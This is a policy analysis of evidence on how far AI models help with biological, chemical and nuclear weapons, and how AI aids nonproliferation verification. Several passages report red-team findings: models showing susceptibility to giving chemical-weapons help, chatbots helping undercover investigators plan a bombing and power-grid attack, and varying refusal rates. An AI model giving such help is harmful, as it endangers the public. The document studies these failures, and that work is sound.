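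Active Site says it will repeat its trial, but does not appear to have published a second one. Righetti, who helped run the first trial, writes that four new frontier models came out during it. He wants a trial about every six months and thinks the shortage of people who can organise one is a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than one leading biology benchmark cost.

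### Skilled users

A trained biologist starts with the skills that the novices lacked, and may do more with the same advice. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers have been studying the wrong people, because AI will make experts dangerous before novices. The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence about experts comes from AI developers and is about written plans.

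Anthropic has reported stronger results on written tasks than OpenAI did in 2024. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates who used the model did almost twice as well on a written virology task as those who had only the internet. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic reported that experts scored an average of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. None of the plans they wrote was fully workable.

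Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 partly by having experts use the model and rate it from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the company's judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts. This is a serious weakness, because replacing one or two of them could have changed the result.

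Anthropic also ran a planning exercise in which five biologists with doctorates and experts in using AI had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, though the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no group attempted it without AI, so the exercise can't show how much the model added.

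Knowledge still matters because the model makes mistakes that sound reasonable. Testers recorded overconfident plans, quantities that turned out to be guesses, and scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. This may be one reason experts gain more from AI than novices, even when both receive the same answers.

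Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. The lower one is for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the higher one is for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach the higher threshold. For the lower one, the opening summary of its document states as a judgement that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The detailed section, however, says that it is difficult to be fully confident, and that the company treats such models as over the threshold to be conservative. An official who read only the summary would not learn that this classification is a precaution.

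Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares experts with and without AI in a wet lab. Righetti explains that such a trial would be much harder to run than the novice trial, because experts are difficult to recruit, original research has no agreed measure of success, and dangerous subjects need closer oversight. As a result, direct evidence is scarcest for experts, who could probably do the most with AI's help.

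### Designing biological molecules

Designing biological molecules used to require specialised software, but general-purpose models are now gaining the ability to do it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do some of this design work on their own. This has many legitimate uses, but it also gives some of the abilities of specialised tools to more people who might misuse them.

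Anthropic measured such abilities in two tests with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, Mythos 5.1 had to work out from a set of measurements how a molecule's sequence affects its function, and then design better sequences. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for such work. Each had two to three hours, and Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them. In the other test, it predicted more accurately than a specialised protein model used on its own which altered protein shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly.

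These results are impressive, but both tests were narrow. Anthropic itself calls good scores on them necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model can design new sequences or predict their properties. The results are evidence about whether AI could extend what experts can do, and have little bearing on what an amateur could manage.

AI agents may raise that ceiling further. GovAI points out that agents let experts try far more designs than before, and that in some early cases AI already plans the experiments and people carry them out. In those cases the AI supplies much of the scientific judgement, an arrangement that none of the trials with novices tested.

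### What users can get, and what some have tried

Most of these studies tested models with their protections reduced or removed, so they measured more capability than the public can easily obtain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. But the public version passes requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the latest release, which has one underlying model in two versions, with the less restricted one available only to approved organisations.

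Safeguards vary between models. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that almost 90 per cent of their novices showed no sign of difficulty with model safeguards. But these novices were answering test questions, not asking for help with an attack, so the figure does not show how a model would respond to an openly malicious request.

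Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) also provides some evidence of real attempts. It covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, nearly all of it with models weaker than Fable and Mythos. Five of its case studies concern biology, and the users in them were researchers, which fits the view that skilled people deserve more attention.

News outlets described these cases differently. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* refers to research that could aid weapons development. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents the weapons purpose as fact in its title, although the article explains that vaccine research can look very similar. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation".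 The cases show that some researchers ask AI for help with worrying work, but not that those researchers wanted a weapon or that AI brought anyone closer to having one.

### Why benchmarks and trials disagree

Novices gained much on a computer and little in the laboratory. The age of the models does not explain this, because Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both offered their participants o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The work, however, was different. An expert who writes a benchmark question has already recognised the problem and described it in the right terms, while a novice whose cells are dying may not notice, or may not know which details to mention. A wrong ingredient can also spoil every later step, whereas a wrong test answer loses only one mark. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, which would explain why participants valued YouTube so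 highly.

The trial may also have underestimated AI because participants used it badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images can help a model identify mistakes. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so it is not clear that heavier use alone would have changed the result, though better tools or more experience might have.

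Part of the disagreement is statistical. Zhang and colleagues had answers to many questions, while the main result of the laboratory trial depends on nine successes. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is below the gain of about three and a half times that Zhang and colleagues found, but not far below. Comparing "4.16 times more accurate" with "no significant difference" makes the two studies seem further apart than they are.

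An official who has seen only the benchmark scores could conclude that anyone with a chatbot now has a virologist's abilities, and might then concentrate on amateurs and overlook the trained people and laboratories that can turn advice into results. If the official has seen only the trial, they could conclude that AI makes no difference and postpone safeguards that take months to develop, even though the trial covered one kind of user and models that are now more than a year old. Righetti says the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but he warns against basing a decision on it alone. The laboratory evidence for novices using mid-2025 AI is compatible with anything from no help to a success rate a little over two and a half times as high, and there is no comparable range for trained biologists.

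## How much does AI help with chemical and nuclear weapons?

Researchers have run controlled trials of AI's effect on biological work, but no public equivalent appears to exist for chemical or nuclear weapons. Anyone designing a nuclear trial would soon need classified information to judge the answers, and the published chemical tests mostly measure whether a model answers correctly or refuses to answer. Officials therefore depend heavily on specialists' judgment.

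### What specialists thought in 2025

Much of the available expert judgement comes from the year-long study behind Bajema and Zarka's paper. After initial interviews, the project team sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions, with a mix of ratings and written comments. It covered every stage of weapons development, as well as attack planning and disinformation. Respondents answered only the parts that matched their expertise. Most core nuclear questions had 20 to 42 respondents, biological ones 29 to 53 and chemical ones 17 to 34. The team also held a workshop where experts from government, universities and industry discussed the findings and sketched near-future scenarios.

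Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected it to speed up the work of people who already have skills and resources, and to do much less to bring novices up to their level. The laboratory trial of novices in biology fits that view, but can't confirm that the same is true for other weapons.

The experts saw disinformation and help with planning attacks as the most immediate risks. Neither depends on progress with the weapon itself. A convincing false report of a gas attack can cause panic, and false advice during a real attack can hamper the emergency response. But the experts ranked these risks by how soon they might occur. An official who reads the list as a ranking of possible harm would wrongly conclude that disinformation is more dangerous than a working chemical weapon.

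The survey was too small to give precise estimates. If 12 out of 17 randomly chosen specialists agreed with a statement (71 per cent), the share among all specialists could still be anywhere from about 44 to 90 per cent. The respondents were also not chosen at random. Most came from the United States and allied countries, and the team deliberately favoured people who advise or support governments. Such people know how real programmes work, but they may also have read the same assessments and share the same blind spots. The paper describes the results in phrases such as "most respondents" and "strong consensus", without percentages, so readers cannot tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity.

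The respondents were also judging AI systems that newer ones have since surpassed. Their views on how well a model can plan a long piece of technical work may already be out of date, although their views on the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material should go out of date slowly.

The paper is inconsistent about who gains most from AI. It states in its summary that the greatest risks come from those with existing expertise and resources, and elsewhere it names capable states as the biggest beneficiaries. But in its tables on biological and chemical weapons, it assigns the greatest advantage to a middle group, such as scientists who know their field but not weapons work. Both could be true if states gain most in absolute terms and the middle group gains most relative to where it started. The difference affects policy because intelligence agencies already watch state programmes closely, but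 there are too many people with chemistry degrees to watch.

### Why nuclear material remains the main barrier

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making it takes large plants, a lot of money and years of skilled work, and AI does not remove any of those requirements. The basic science has been public for decades. Bajema and Zarka's experts therefore thought AI could make nuclear programmes more efficient but would have little effect on who can have one.

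The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) came to a similar view. The forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, held workshops with nuclear security experts during 2025. The experts said that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality material, not dangerous knowledge. This support is only partly independent, because the forum's partner in the workshops was the VCDNP, which also published Bajema and Zarka's paper. The participants concentrated on the theft of material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. They set weapon design aside because they could not discuss it usefully without classified information.

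For a terrorist group, theft is the more plausible route to fissile material. Operators protect it with several independent layers of security, so that no single failure lets an intruder through, and they guard the most sensitive material most heavily. These defences work partly because outsiders don't know the details. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI could weaken that protection by piecing together scattered public information about a site, or by helping someone deceive its staff. The experts described this as speeding up existing threats, not creating new ones. They also noted that none of these abilities is specific to nuclear sites, and that testing facilities' defences may be more useful than testing AI models' nuclear knowledge.

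States have more to gain. Most of the experts in the 2025 survey agreed that predictive AI could help with simulation and design if good data were available. They also saw some potential for troubleshooting enrichment and for making components with 3D printers, but doubted that printing would help with the most specialised parts. Established nuclear powers have already refined their designs and would gain little. Newcomers could gain more, but they lack the classified data needed to train a custom system. Bajema and Zarka point to theft as one way around this, since nuclear powers that digitise their weapons information give hackers, who may themselves use AI, more to steal.

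### The race between hiding and detecting

A state that makes its own fissile material must also keep the work secret, usually for years. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies that help a state hide a nuclear programme and technologies that help others find it. They express the balance as a simple subtraction:

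RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P is the proliferator's ability to avoid detection at time t, D is the world's ability to detect, and RAI stands for "relative advantage index". A negative result means detection is ahead. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives −30. They chose these numbers, rather than deriving them from measurements, to reflect what they regard as the current consensus that detectors have a clear lead.

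Commercial demand drives AI forward regardless of any interest in weapons, so Allison and Herzog assume that P follows a smooth S-shaped curve, rising very fast and then levelling off. Governments and international agencies, by contrast, tend to improve detection in jumps, often after a shock. For instance, inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, and its discovery led to an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it. In the model, a long wait between jumps gives those hiding a programme time to catch up.

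How soon hiding would overtake detection depends almost entirely on how fast P is assumed to grow. If P doubled every two years while D stayed at 50, it would take about two years and eight months. If P doubled every five years, it would take more than six and a half years, and a single improvement in detection could delay it further. Nobody has measured the true rate. Allison and Herzog accept this and present the index as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. Their scenarios range from one in which AI's contribution soon levels off to one in which it removes major obstacles to a bomb.

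A state's chances of hiding a nuclear weapons programme could also affect what it attempts. A government that expects to be discovered may prefer to build up civilian nuclear technology and postpone any decision about weapons, while one that thinks it can escape notice may start a secret programme. A false belief that AI makes hiding easy could therefore itself be dangerous if a government acted on it.

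The weakest part of the argument is the link between better AI and better hiding. Allison and Herzog explain that enriching uranium and separating plutonium usually require large facilities or produce detectable emissions, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material for that reason. AI that helped only with design would speed up work that is already the hardest to detect, but states would still have to produce the material. AI would help them hide a program much more if it let them produce the material in smaller or less conspicuous plants. Allison and Herzog think this could happen when states combine AI with advanced manufacturing. The experts in the 2025 survey expected smaller gains, mostly in non-nuclear parts.

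Another political scientist, Montgomery, has argued that states may struggle to absorb AI into nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have skilled users, and they compare these users to the drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of Ukraine's military drone operations. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because a racing pilot's skill carries over directly to a military drone, while someone skilled at using a language model still has to learn how to run an enrichment plant.

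### AI in nuclear command and early warning

Several nuclear-armed states are also testing or using AI to support early warning of incoming attacks and to help with targeting. These uses do not spread weapons to anyone else, but diplomats can easily confuse them with proliferation because both are discussed as "AI and nuclear weapons". Export controls and inspections address the spread of weapons, but not how an existing nuclear power decides whether to fire.

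There is a good case that this is the larger nuclear danger. These states already have the weapons, so the difficulty of obtaining fissile material offers no protection, and a mistake could start a nuclear war. Bajema and Zarka warn of escalation or miscalculation in a crisis, and of fabricated images or statements that mislead leaders about an opponent's intentions. Allison and Herzog point out that scholars have also studied this subject much more than whether language models help states acquire nuclear weapons.

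Accuracy alone would not remove the danger. A system that checked for an attack every minute and raised a false alarm only once in a million checks would still produce a false alarm about every two years. Since real nuclear attacks are very rare, nearly all its alarms would be false. Safety would depend on people having the time and confidence to doubt the machine. AI could make such doubt less likely if it shortened the time for a decision, or if officers had learned to trust it because it was usually right.

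AI could also reduce the danger by combining information from more sensors and filtering out false alarms, which Bajema and Zarka list among its uses. Whether it would do more good than harm depends on the system and how people use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people, recommends independent review, records of what such systems do, tests of how people work with them, and stricter approval as the risk rises. These precautions are sensible, but outside governments can't easily check whether a nuclear power has adopted them.

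### Chemical weapons: help at every stage, with limits

Chemical weapons don't require anything as scarce as fissile material, and much of the relevant equipment also has ordinary industrial uses. Chemistry is also a good subject for AI, because researchers have large amounts of public data on molecules. The experts in the 2025 survey expected AI to contribute something at every stage, but they saw substantial obstacles at each:

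| Stage | Where AI may help | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Predicting toxicity and proposing molecules | Proving that a prediction holds in a laboratory |
| Acquisition | Finding suppliers and deceiving them | Obtaining large quantities without attracting attention |
| Production | Monitoring and adjusting processes | Expert staff, suitable facilities and safe handling |
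| Weaponisation | Suggesting designs for equipment | Making a product that is stable and works as intended |
| Delivery | Planning an attack | Avoiding exposure or discovery beforehand |

Agreement was strongest about toxicity prediction, where tools already existed and were improving quickly. But an attacker with a prediction still has to do the practical work, and few attackers need a new poison unless they want to avoid controls on listed chemicals. Accordingly, Bajema and Zarka's tables show the largest gains for people with some training in chemistry and people trying to get around export controls.

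Automation is harder to assess. The survey respondents thought the claim that AI could automate most stages of production was exaggerated, and the study judged automated chemical synthesis less advanced than automated biology. Six months later, the OPCW working group was more concerned about where automated laboratories were heading. A customer could in principle use software to plan how to make a molecule and then have a remote laboratory make it, without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment. Inspectors and customs officers, who look for suspicious purchases, would then see only part of what was happening.

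The working group therefore recommends that the OPCW keep a current list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that give the public access without identity checks. It also proposes a list of warning signs that national authorities could use to recognise misuse, including unusual patterns of requests on such platforms. Only the companies would be able to see some of these signs, so governments would need their cooperation. According to one policy review that the group cites, the safety and security problems of automated laboratories are manageable, provided that people remain accountable and cybersecurity is strong. The group drew on published research and invited experts, so its assessment is also informed judgement, though more recent than the 2025 survey.

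### What developers and governments have tested

AI developers assess chemical and nuclear risks, but their published results rarely show how much a model would help someone. Anthropic puts chemical and biological weapons in one category. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it judged that the model fell short of the threshold for helping to create novel weapons of either kind, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which agrees with the experts' view of who gains most. Because Anthropic assesses the two kinds of weapon together, officials cannot tell how much of the concern relates to chemistry.

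Most of the evidence behind such judgements seems to concern biology. Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 was headed as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but its tests dealt with subjects such as virology and DNA. According to MCNAIR, the company's newest automated test for the higher threshold is an RNA design task.

*Mind the Chemical Gap*, an article in the intelligence newsletter osint4cbrne, argues that developers have used biological tests as a substitute for chemical ones. It notes that OpenAI also combines the two fields and uses biological tests as the indicator for its higher thresholds. The original reason, that a contagious disease could kill far more people than a chemical attack, was sensible. But the substitution works only while a model's abilities in the two fields rise together. If a model became much better at chemistry alone, a biological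 test might not detect the change. The newsletter suggests that the OPCW report makes the same criticism, but the commentary it cites for this dates from November 2025, four months before the report came out. The developers' own lists of tests still largely support the newsletter's argument.

Some chemical benchmarks exist, including ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 prompts. According to osint4cbrne, they all measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it. The biology trials showed that a model's score can be very different from what a person achieves with its help. There has been no such trial in chemistry, so it is unknown whether the same is true there.

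Press coverage can exaggerate the results of a narrow test. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* covers a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In new tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor showed "elevated susceptibility" to misuse, including giving some help towards chemical weapons. This failure of the models' safeguards deserves attention, but the tests examined whether the models would cooperate. Nobody developed a chemical weapon, though the headline might lead a reader to think someone had.

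For nuclear weapons, governments have to do much of the testing themselves. In the United States, this is done by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA was testing whether Anthropic's Claude would reveal sensitive information. A month earlier, President Biden had called on the department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year looking for dangerous behaviour in Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of warning signs, at a secrecy level that let its engineers use it.

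Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that separates worrying questions about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. In tests it caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 would probably pass a test with a few hundred examples and still flag about 100 in every million harmless conversations in real use. More importantly, these figures measure how well the classifier recognises a question, not how useful the model's answer would have been.

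Secrecy makes it harder to find out how much AI helps with these weapons. A company without access to classified information cannot easily tell which of its model's answers would help a weapons programme, and a government that can tell has good reason not to publish the results. The Frontier Model Forum wants experts to design tests that avoid secret material. Until such tests exist, most diplomats will have to rely on summaries from governments and companies whose evidence they cannot examine.

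### Known attempts and plots

Real cases could show how much AI helps attackers outside tests, but most of those on public record involve conventional violence. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, has counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The count covers plots of every kind, so it doesn't measure attempts to obtain chemical or nuclear weapons. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) also cites interviews in which members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said that they use chatbots "a lot", including to make their explosives more powerful. This evidence shows that some violent groups now readily use AI, which weakens the argument that attackers will ignore it and keep to familiar methods. But it doesn't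 show that the chatbots helped them, and a plotter might have found the same information elsewhere.

US federal investigators recently tested this kind of assistance by posing as ordinary users. Four widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, helped them plan a mass-casualty bombing and a separate attack on the power grid (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). This supports the 2025 experts' view that planning is among the nearest risks, because much of the planning is the same whatever the weapon. However, the exercise did not involve chemical or nuclear weapons, and getting help from a chatbot does not show that the help was better than an internet search.

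In August 2026 a Croatian newspaper reported that ChatGPT's safety system had raised an alarm about a Brazilian farmer who was allegedly planning to kill his eight-year-old son (Barić, 2026, *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik*). The alert reached the FBI, and police arrested the farmer. The newspaper links the case to ricin, a poison that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls, but the alleged plan was to murder one child, not to cause mass casualties. Companies are most likely to discover people like this, who use a monitored public chatbot. A state laboratory running its own model on its own computers would not set off such an alarm.

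## What can AI do for nonproliferation work?

People who try to stop the spread of weapons can use AI too, but Bajema and Zarka note that most of the interest after ChatGPT's release went to new risks rather than opportunities. So far, the opportunities lie mainly in checking large amounts of material. In 2025 the IAEA kept almost 1,400 cameras running at nuclear sites, obtained over 2,800 satellite images from commercial suppliers and made nearly 3,000 checks in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency's workload is growing while its budget is under strain, so software that saves staff time is valuable even if it never uncovers a secret weapons programme.

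### Reviewing surveillance and declarations

Cameras record what happens at a nuclear site between inspections. Inspectors later review the footage to confirm that the operator has used nuclear material as declared, but much of it is irrelevant. To shorten the review, developers train software on images that inspectors have labelled. The software picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened, and inspectors concentrate on those.

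By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised software of this kind at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency reported substantial savings in inspectors' time but gave no figure. The eight facilities so far are a small share of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations where the agency works.

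Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, are now introducing a similar tool across the EU. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which developed the tool, reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that it can cut the number of events needing close human review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. This figure shows what the tool can achieve, not the average reduction. The centre also states that the tool still spots everything that matters, which is the more important claim for safeguards but one that a fall in workload can't prove.

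The tool's developers had to work around a shortage of data. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains that no ready-made models exist for the relevant objects, that facilities differ greatly and that labelling images takes a long time. The developers therefore train a separate small model for each camera and area of interest by adding a yes-or-no classifier to an existing general vision model. To reduce labelling, the software selects the most useful images for an inspector to label and applies the inspector's answers to similar images. Each model takes little effort to train, but somebody has to repeat the process for every camera, and probably again when a facility changes its layout.

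Camera review suits AI partly because the software only has to detect activity, such as the movement of a container, rather than recognise a theft. Inspectors judge whether the activity matches the declaration. Such activity happens often for legitimate reasons, so developers have real examples for training and testing.

The IAEA also uses AI to digitize declarations that arrive on paper, which reduces manual typing. A misread quantity could create a false discrepancy or hide a real one, so staff still need to check the results.

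Other tools are still in development. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025), an article in Arms Control Today, describes a model that two US national laboratories are developing to look for anomalies in data from reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. It adds that the CTBTO, which monitors for nuclear tests, is exploring AI for its own data. At one of the same laboratories, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues built a tool that lets users search surveillance images by typing what they are looking for (*FatCat*, 2026). Participants in a training exercise liked it, which is a reason to continue the research but doesn't show how often the tool finds the right image.

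### Reading satellite images

Satellite images can reveal sites that a state has not declared. Analysts compare images of the same place over time, looking for new buildings, unusual traffic or other signs of nuclear work. A trained model can screen many more images than people can and flag changes or objects for an analyst to examine.

The IAEA already uses AI on satellite images and scientific publications to check whether states' declarations are complete, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It is less clear how much of the image reading is automated. In its 2025 report, the IAEA credited machine learning with progress in collecting and processing open-source information, but its account of satellite work covered new kinds of images and quicker access to them. The agency still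 wants to develop or improve its ability to detect changes in large volumes of data and to analyze radar and thermal images, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

Training data are a harder problem here than in camera review. Few secret nuclear sites have been discovered, and the states that built them had good reason to make them look ordinary. A model trained on known facilities may therefore miss another secret site or flag hundreds of harmless factories. In January 2025, the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna for a workshop on AI. One proposal from the workshop was that the agency create its own tests for satellite analysis to find out how models perform under safeguards conditions, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*. Parada and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate the images.

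Better software could not replace a state's declarations or the access needed to verify them, because even perfect image analysis would not show what is inside a building. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in January that without such declarations and access, it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted.

### Screening trade and shipping records

A state or group that can't make the equipment it needs has to buy it, often through front companies. AI can look for signs of this by matching buyers' names against lists of restricted companies, allowing for different spellings, or by flagging transactions that don't fit the usual pattern. Both methods need good records of goods, routes and owners. A model also needs confirmed cases to learn what smuggling looks like.

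Name matching is already in commercial use. Pan and Cheng report that Toshiba uses machine learning to check its customers against export control lists, although their source is the company that supplies the software. They also report that banks use machine learning to detect illicit transfers of money, and that US nuclear security officials have been developing tools to identify illicit procurement. Their more ambitious proposals are to use LLMs to identify controlled goods, investigate buyers and search far more transactions than people can, and to use models that interpret pictures to help customs officers recognise sensitive items. The IAEA already uses trade information in its analysis and wants to build up its ability to track nuclear trade.

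A tool for this work can sound very accurate and still disappoint. Take an example with invented figures, in which customs officers screen 100,000 shipments and ten of them are illicit. Their detector has 99 per cent sensitivity, which means it flags 99 per cent of illicit shipments. It also has 99 per cent specificity, which means it clears 99 per cent of legitimate ones. Rounded to whole shipments, the results are:

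| | Illicit | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| No alarm | 0 | 98,990 | 98,990 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the detector works as advertised, because it wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate shipments, and that is far more than the ten illicit ones. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector classifies 99 per cent of shipments correctly, but a program that cleared every shipment would be right 99.99 per cent of the time without catching any illicit ones.

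The detector is very useful if officers treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, because it narrows 100,000 shipments to 1,010 and keeps nearly all the illicit ones. Seizing everything it flagged would stop about 1,000 lawful deliveries to catch ten smugglers. At an hour per check, reviewing the flagged shipments would take one person about six months, compared with 50 years for all 100,000. Suppose the reviewers consult licences and company records, correctly identify nine of the ten illicit shipments and wrongly keep 5 per cent of the legitimate ones. They are left with about 59 shipments, nine of them illicit, which is few enough to open and inspect.

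Human review helps this much only if the reviewers have information that the detector lacked, because someone who looks at the same data may repeat its mistake. Reviewers may also get bored and miss real cases when 99 alarms in 100 are false. If bored reviewers recognised only half of the illicit shipments, the whole process would catch five out of ten, even with a nearly perfect detector.

A supplier would also struggle to prove that the detector's sensitivity is 99 per cent. Proving it at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would require the detector to catch about 300 known illicit shipments without missing one. Few governments are likely to have that many confirmed cases for a single kind of nuclear or chemical equipment.

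### Searching, translating and drafting

Most of the work described so far uses predictive systems, whereas LLMs are better suited to documents. The IAEA's safeguards department has introduced a chatbot that runs offline on its own computers to keep confidential information inside the agency. The agency describes the chatbot mainly as an aid to administrative work, and still wants better ways to process documents in many languages on its secure network. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA* reports that a separate partnership with Atomic Canyon, a US company, aims to make the agency's unclassified information easier to use.

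Bajema thinks AI could also support treaty negotiations. A delegate could ask a model to find every earlier use of a disputed phrase, compare two drafts, translate another country's statement or suggest compromise wording. Small delegations might gain most, because they have few people to do this work. The model could draw on treaties and conference papers, which are usually public, but diplomats should not paste their delegation's unpublished instructions into a public chatbot.

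The main danger is mistakes that read well. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates an obligation and "should" does not, so a fluent translation that confuses them can misstate what a state has agreed to. The IAEA workshop noted that a model connected to trusted documents can show which ones it used, so a delegate can check the original. It also warned that such a model may still give a wrong answer when the documents don't contain the right one.

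### Obstacles to adoption

Secrecy makes training data scarce for nearly all these uses, so some researchers make artificial data. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, presents a dataset of real and computer-generated pictures of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Artificial pictures are cheap to make, but a model trained on them may learn details that real pictures lack, so developers have to test it on real ones.

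AI also gives attackers something new to hack. Someone who could alter a model's training data, for example, might teach it to ignore a particular kind of movement. Bajema points out that such weaknesses are relatively new to nonproliferation work, which has long relied on physical measures such as seals and inspections. The IAEA has started a research project on protecting AI in nuclear facilities, including against manipulated data, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*.

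Another difficulty is that people usually can't tell why a neural network reached a result. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, write that methods for making AI explainable reduce its performance and still fall short of a human explanation. This matters a great deal when one government accuses another of cheating, because the accused state will not accept a score from a program it can't examine, and other states may not either.

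The IAEA has already faced this distrust. In October 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, denied that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a United Nations meeting. He reportedly said that AI helps sort information and that inspectors draw the conclusions. The IAEA workshop had taken the same position earlier that year.

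Keeping AI in this supporting role solves much of the problem. If software flags suspicious footage for an inspector, the agency can base its finding on the footage and does not have to defend the software. This helps less with missed events, because nobody looks closely at what the software discards. Inspectors could check a random sample of the discarded material, though that would take back some of the time the software saved.

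Money is short as well. The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but the agency depends heavily on voluntary contributions to develop new tools. Its 17 top priorities for outside support include advanced analysis with AI and better AI literacy among staff. Pan and Cheng think private companies lack a reason to help, and propose taxing AI developers according to how much their models add to the risks from weapons. Companies could earn credits by building nonproliferation tools. The proposal addresses a real lack of incentives, but the tax would require measuring each model's risk, which Pan and Cheng accept may be impossible to do precisely.

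### Expecting too little and too much

Officials may overlook these benefits because they are undramatic, such as an inspector in Luxembourg finishing a video review early. Diplomatic meetings also do little to draw attention to them. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, describes discussions of AI at NPT meetings as vague, and Pan and Cheng say that multilateral talks have dealt mostly with military AI. Alvira argues that AI's uses in IAEA safeguards could be a less divisive area for states to cooperate on.

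People can just as easily expect too much of AI. Someone who hears that a tool cuts review by 98 per cent may assume that it makes inspectors far more likely to catch a cheat, although it may only let them reach the same conclusion sooner. Lists of AI tools also tend to mix research projects with working systems. Pan and Cheng write that the technology for better tools already exists, but several of their examples were still under development or described only what AI might do. A ministry that trusted such a list might cut inspectors' posts before the software could do their work. It might also spend money on analysis when the obstacle is a state that refuses to let inspectors in.

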